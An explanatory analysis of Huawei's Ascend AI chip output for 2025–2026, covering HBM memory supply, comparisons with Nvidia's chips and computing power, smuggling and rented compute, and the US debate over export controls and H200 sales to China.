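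| Chip | Memory | Finished chips |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably not HBM | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign stockpile | 430,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Patel and colleagues had expected Huawei to make fewer than 1 million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. The 950PR accounts for most of the difference, since the other three rows add up to only 750,000. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models.

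Huawei found a use for it by splitting the work. To answer a question, a language model first processes the whole prompt, a stage called prefill, and then produces the answer piece by piece, a stage called decode. Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic for each byte the chip reads from memory. Decode reads the model's weights again and again, so it needs fast memory. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill. It has 128 gigabytes of memory, the same as a 910C, but its bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second is half the 910C's.

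Epoch AI infers the type of memory partly from a purported photograph of the 950PR, in which the memory modules are too far from the processor dies to be HBM. They are more likely LPDDR, a cheaper memory that CXMT already makes in large quantities, or a custom design.

The 950DT has the same processor dies and 4 terabytes per second of bandwidth. It can't use the old Samsung stacks, which are mostly 16-gigabyte HBM2E, because its smaller version needs four faster stacks of 24 gigabytes and its larger version needs four of 36. Epoch therefore assigns the remaining stockpile to the 910C and expects Huawei to keep making that chip.

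Epoch's total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips in 2026. The match provides limited support because half of Epoch's total, the 750,000 950PRs, is planned output taken from another press report. DIGITIMES attributes more than half of its 2.123 million Chinese accelerators to Huawei, or at least 1.06 million, which is compatible with Epoch's figure or a considerably lower one.

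The forecasts for domestic memory aren't independent either. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, though 2 million stacks would cover only the low end of that range, even before losses. Epoch's forecast of 240,000 950DTs is similar, but it is based on SemiAnalysis's wafer figures, in which CXMT's HBM capacity grows from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. The forecasts are also for different chips. At an 80% packaging yield, Epoch's 950DTs need only about 1.2 million stacks, though each stack holds more memory.

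Much higher figures circulated in Washington. According to a Bloomberg report quoted by the House Select Committee on the CCP, the White House considered estimates that 910C capacity would reach "a few million" in 2026 when it approved selling Nvidia's H200 to China. The committee opposed those sales. Even 2 million 910Cs would need 16 million HBM stacks, more than all the foreign memory SemiAnalysis counted. SMIC might be able to supply the dies, but no known source could supply that much memory.

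### Where would new HBM come from?

By late 2026 CXMT was making only small quantities of HBM3E, the type of memory in the H200, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, says risk production, the trial stage before full manufacturing, began in August and mass production is expected at the end of the year. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* suggests mass production will start in 2027.

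CXMT's low yields are a large part of the problem. HardverFokusz.hu gives 30% for making the memory wafers and 70% for the later steps, for a combined yield of about 21%. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) gives 20% to 30%. SK Hynix yields roughly 70%, according to EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* (2026), so CXMT must process about three times as much silicon for each working stack.

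This makes Epoch's estimate of 240,000 950DTs for 2026 look too high. Epoch assumes a five-month lag, so wafers started in August would become finished chips in January 2027. To reach Epoch's number, Huawei would have needed plenty of suitable memory from earlier CXMT production or from XMC. But Downing (2026) reported on 25 November, in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet. Without any domestic HBM, Epoch's total would fall to 1.26 million, nearly all of it 950PRs and 910Cs.

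Rising prices also suggest a shortage. Huawei raised the indicated price of a 950DT card by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), which cites Reuters. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese rival, raised the price of its next chip by 20% to 30%. Reuters' sources linked the increases to the sharply rising cost of HBM.

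Huawei has some HBM for the 950DT, which it sells under its own brand, but Downing notes that Huawei doesn't say where the memory comes from. CXMT is the obvious candidate, but EconoTimes names Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, not Huawei, as the customers for CXMT's October engineering samples. XMC is another possibility, though Epoch AI assumes that it makes only a tenth as much HBM as CXMT. The memory could also be rebranded foreign HBM3 that reached China after the controls. A teardown of a 950DT would probably show who made the memory, as one did for the 910C.

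## How does Huawei's output compare with Nvidia's and with China's needs?

Huawei made 700,000 to 800,000 chips in 2025, about a sixth as many as Nvidia. Huawei's share of computing power was much smaller, because the average Nvidia chip that year was more than three times as fast as a 910C.

### Chip against chip

Manufacturers rate a chip's speed in petaflops, or thousands of trillions of arithmetic operations per second. The rating depends on the number format, because a chip can process shorter, less precise numbers faster. The table compares rated speeds for 16-bit numbers, which all five chips support.

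| Chip | 16-bit speed, petaflops | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei 910C | 0.78 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| Nvidia H100 | 0.99 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 0.99 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.5 | 192 GB | 8 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.5 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s |

The 910C's specifications are close to those of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. It has 79% of the H100's arithmetic speed, nearly the same bandwidth and more memory. But researchers at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, found that the 910C performed only 60% as well as an H100 in use, according to McGuire. That is about three-quarters of what would be expected from its rated speed. McGuire uses the result as evidence about training, though he doesn't say what task DeepSeek tested.

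Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, is well ahead of both. The B300 does arithmetic faster than the B200 mainly with 4-bit numbers, which companies increasingly use to run trained models. Epoch AI lists the B300 at 13.5 petaflops for 4-bit arithmetic, compared with 2 for Huawei's Ascend 950.

The 950 is also slower than the 910C it follows and has only about half the rated speed of an H100. McGuire expects the Ascend 960, due at the end of 2027, to be Huawei's first chip to beat the H200. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) confirms that date and describes Huawei's chips as still trailing Nvidia's best.

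### The CloudMatrix 384

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, so that any chip can exchange data with any other at full speed. The system delivers about 300 petaflops, against 180 for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a single rack of 72 Blackwell chips. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, estimate that Huawei's system also has 3.6 times the memory and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's.

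The CloudMatrix draws 4.1 times as much power as Nvidia's system and uses about 2.5 times as much energy per operation. Its network is also more complex, with 6,912 optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light and back. In 2022 Nvidia announced a 256-chip system similar to the CloudMatrix but never put it into production, because it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Patel and colleagues think China can supply the electricity, since it has added the equivalent of the US grid since 2011.

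Each CloudMatrix uses more than five times as many chips as an Nvidia NVL72 rack, so Huawei can match Nvidia system for system and still supply far less computing power in total. The 653,000 910Cs that SemiAnalysis counted for 2025 would have filled 1,700 CloudMatrix systems, with the combined arithmetic speed of about 2,800 NVL72 racks. Nvidia made enough Blackwell chips that year for about 50,000 racks.

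### Speed times quantity

McGuire compares the two companies' total output by multiplying each chip's speed by the number made. He measures speed by total processing performance (TPP), which US export rules also use. TPP is operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long has the same TPP.

He runs the calculation for two levels of Huawei production. The high case doubles the median case in every year.

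| Year | Huawei chips, median and high case | Nvidia chips | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 400,000 and 800,000 | 4.5 million | Under 3% and about 5% |
| 2026 | 1 million and 2 million | 6.75 million | About 2% and 4% |
| 2027 | 2 million and 4 million | 10.1 million | 1% and 2% |

Huawei's share falls even though its chip count grows fivefold, because it moves to the slower 950 while Nvidia's chips keep getting faster.

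The 2025 result is easy to check. McGuire assumes that 80% of Nvidia's chips, or 3.6 million, are Blackwells and the other 900,000 are from the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. A Hopper has about 1.25 times the TPP of a 910C, and the best Blackwell has about five times. If every Blackwell matched the best one, Nvidia's output would equal 19.1 million 910Cs, and Huawei's share would be 2.1% in the median case and 4.2% in the high case.

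Those shares are minimums because many of the Blackwells were B200s, which are about 3.2 times as fast as a 910C. If all of them were B200s, the shares would be 3.2% and 6.3%. The Wire China gives McGuire's exact figure for the high case as 5.3%, which falls between the two high-case estimates because Nvidia sold both B200s and faster Blackwells that year.

McGuire considered 800,000 chips an aggressive assumption, but it was closer to the actual count than 400,000 was. He also assumed that every chip was a 910C, which overstates their computing power. If a 910B counts as half a 910C, Huawei's total falls to 4.8% of Nvidia's with SemiAnalysis's mix of models and 3.3% with Bloomberg's. Huawei therefore probably produced between 3% and 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025.

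Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, meaning chips with the combined rated arithmetic speed of 880,000 H100s. About 340,000 of these come from 430,000 910Cs, each counted as 0.79 of an H100, and 540,000 come from 1.07 million 950s, each counted as about 0.51. Epoch expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, worth 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's total is 3.8% of Nvidia's, and reaches only 6% at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty ranges. Without the 240,000 Huawei chips that depend on Chinese-made HBM, it falls to about 3.3%.

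Counting other companies widens the gap between the two countries. McGuire estimates that Google's own AI chips provided computing power equal to 34% of Nvidia's in 2025, while 300,000 chips from Cambricon would provide 12% of Huawei's in the high case. Including both firms would lower China's share from 5.3% to 4.4%.

### What rated speed leaves out

Huawei is closer to Nvidia in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic speed, and bandwidth often matters more when a model is producing an answer. Epoch AI's bandwidth comparison covers only the Huawei chips that use Chinese-made HBM. Together, these have 1.4% of the bandwidth of Nvidia's 2026 output and about 0.5% of its arithmetic speed. Applying the same method to all 1.5 million Huawei chips gives 5% to 6% of Nvidia's bandwidth and 3.8% of its arithmetic speed.

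Accounting for software could instead lower the 3.8% figure, to about 2.9% if DeepSeek's 60% result held for all of Huawei's chips. Training has gone worse than that. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips.

The software gap could narrow faster than the hardware gap. Epoch AI reports that changing only the software running a model raised the output of one Nvidia rack almost fivefold. Chinese AI companies are short of computing power, so they have a strong reason to find and help fix faults in CANN, Huawei's programming software. Huawei has made many of CANN's components open source, and the Ascend 950 can run code written in a style closer to that used for Nvidia chips.

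Larger systems could also help Huawei's chips run closer to their rated speed. Huawei plans to ship the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which links 8,192 chips, at the end of 2026. Linking more chips suits models made of many specialised parts (experts), because each chip holds fewer of them. The CloudMatrix gives every pair of chips a full-speed connection, but Huawei can't do that with 8,192 chips, so data travelling between distant chips may hit congestion. Huawei hasn't published the network measurements that would show how serious this is. Better networking can reduce the time chips spend waiting for data, but it doesn't raise their maximum speed.

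Huawei's chips are not clearly cheaper relative to their performance, either. Epoch AI assumed prices of about $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300, at which the two would offer equal bandwidth per dollar. But by late 2026 Huawei was indicating a price of about $37,000 for the 950DT, at which the B300 offers almost twice as much bandwidth per dollar. Chinese companies can't legally buy a B300, however, so the 950DT competes instead with other Chinese chips and any foreign chips that both Beijing and Washington allow.

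### Where China gets its computing power

China's demand is growing faster than Huawei's output. McGuire estimates that the computing power used for a leading training run has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. By Epoch AI's figures, Huawei will make only about 1.5 times as much computing power in 2026 as in 2025, because most of the year's chips are the slower 950s. DeepSeek has repeatedly said that its biggest constraint is access to computing power.

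Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, or 28% of the market, according to IDC figures reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). The next four Chinese suppliers had a combined 19%. Huawei would have to ship more than 900,000 chips in the second half to reach Epoch's figure of 1.5 million for the year.

Nvidia was still ahead, with 678,000 chips. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Huawei executive Eric Xu claimed in September that Ascend was outselling Nvidia in China, though Huawei admitted that Nvidia's share was hard to measure. Xu's claim could be true for the months after June, but it conflicts with IDC's count for the first half of the year.

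Nvidia could have supplied a third as much computing power as Huawei or five times as much, depending on which Nvidia chips IDC counted. IDC didn't name the products or say whether they included the B200 and B300, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). If all 678,000 were H20s, a slowed-down model that Nvidia designed for China, they were equivalent to about 110,000 H100s. If they were all B200s, they were equivalent to about 1.7 million. Huawei's 572,000 chips were equivalent to roughly 340,000 H100s at the average speed in Epoch's 2026 mix. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) supports the view that the Nvidia chips matter more than their number suggests.

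The count is also hard to reconcile with known legal imports. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, and in January the Commerce Department began considering licences case by case. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records showing that the department had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies by May, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Sellers had asked to ship 3.4 million, Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports.

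If all the approved chips were H200s, they would provide almost exactly as much computing power as Epoch expects from Huawei in all of 2026. But the government's tables mark them "Approved, not shipped", and Nvidia has said that it stopped shipping H200s to China, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Nobody has established how many of the approved chips arrived.

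Smuggling may explain some of the Nvidia chips IDC counted, but its scale is unknown. On 3 December 2026, senators asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a Singapore company at the centre of the smuggling allegations. McGuire writes that Huang's answers were evasive. Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips, though some may have stayed in data centres outside China. At $40,000 each, a billion dollars buys 25,000 B300s, or about 60,000 H100-equivalents, which is 7% of Huawei's expected output for 2026. A few billion dollars of smuggled chips would therefore add significantly to China's supply.

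Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, which was legal until recently. Since 19 November 2026, a data centre has needed a US licence to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop firms from getting around the chip controls through data centres in other countries. An estimate based on chips inside China leaves out this rented computing power, so it will understate what Chinese companies can use. There is no public count of how much they rent.

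### The dispute over the H200

Nvidia used Huawei's output to argue for selling the H200 to China. According to The Wire China, Nvidia told the US government in a report that Huawei had "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand" and that Huawei's production and sales would soar if Nvidia stayed out of China. The White House was also considering high estimates of 910C output, and McGuire writes that concern about competition from Huawei contributed to Trump's decision on the H200.

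The evidence doesn't support the claim about global demand. Even if Huawei had made the million chips that Nvidia attributed to it for 2025, it would have had only about 7% of Nvidia's computing power on McGuire's method. Nvidia's report omitted this difference in performance. Asked about the report, an Nvidia spokesperson pointed instead to leading Chinese models that run well on domestic chips. That is a fair point about quality, but it doesn't address the supply of chips.

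McGuire reads the same output as evidence that the controls are working, and the House Select Committee on the CCP also opposed the sales. Crawford and Mast (2026), who chair two other House committees, said after a classified briefing in April 2026 that controls on chips and chipmaking tools had strengthened the American lead. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, told The Wire China that Huawei's stock of TSMC dies supports this view, because a company that could make enough chips at home wouldn't need to get them from Taiwan.

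This evidence supports the controls on tools and memory, which limit what Huawei can make, more strongly than the ban on selling finished Nvidia chips. The case for that ban depends on what China would do with the chips. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power that year than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. Mast argued at a January hearing that China would probably overtake the United States if it could buy Nvidia's chips freely, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule* (2026). So far, approvals cover less than a third of the chips in McGuire's scenario.

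The best argument against the controls is that they push China towards self-sufficiency. *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reports Huang's claim that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls and that its Chinese competitors have since become "giants". IDC's figures fit this account, as nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers it tracks increased their shipments in the first half of 2026.

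Selling Nvidia's H200s to China would probably not slow Huawei much in the short run. If a shortage of parts limits Huawei's production and it can sell every chip it makes, Nvidia's chips would add to China's supply without replacing Ascends. The effect on Huawei's software could be larger, because every company that has to use Ascends helps Huawei improve that software, and some would switch back to Nvidia if they could.

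Beijing's response makes it doubtful that lifting the ban would undo the push for self-sufficiency. McGuire thought in December 2025 that China was almost certainly refusing Nvidia's H20 as a bargaining tactic to get better chips. Washington then offered the H200, more than six times as fast as the H20, and Beijing still encouraged companies to buy Chinese chips.
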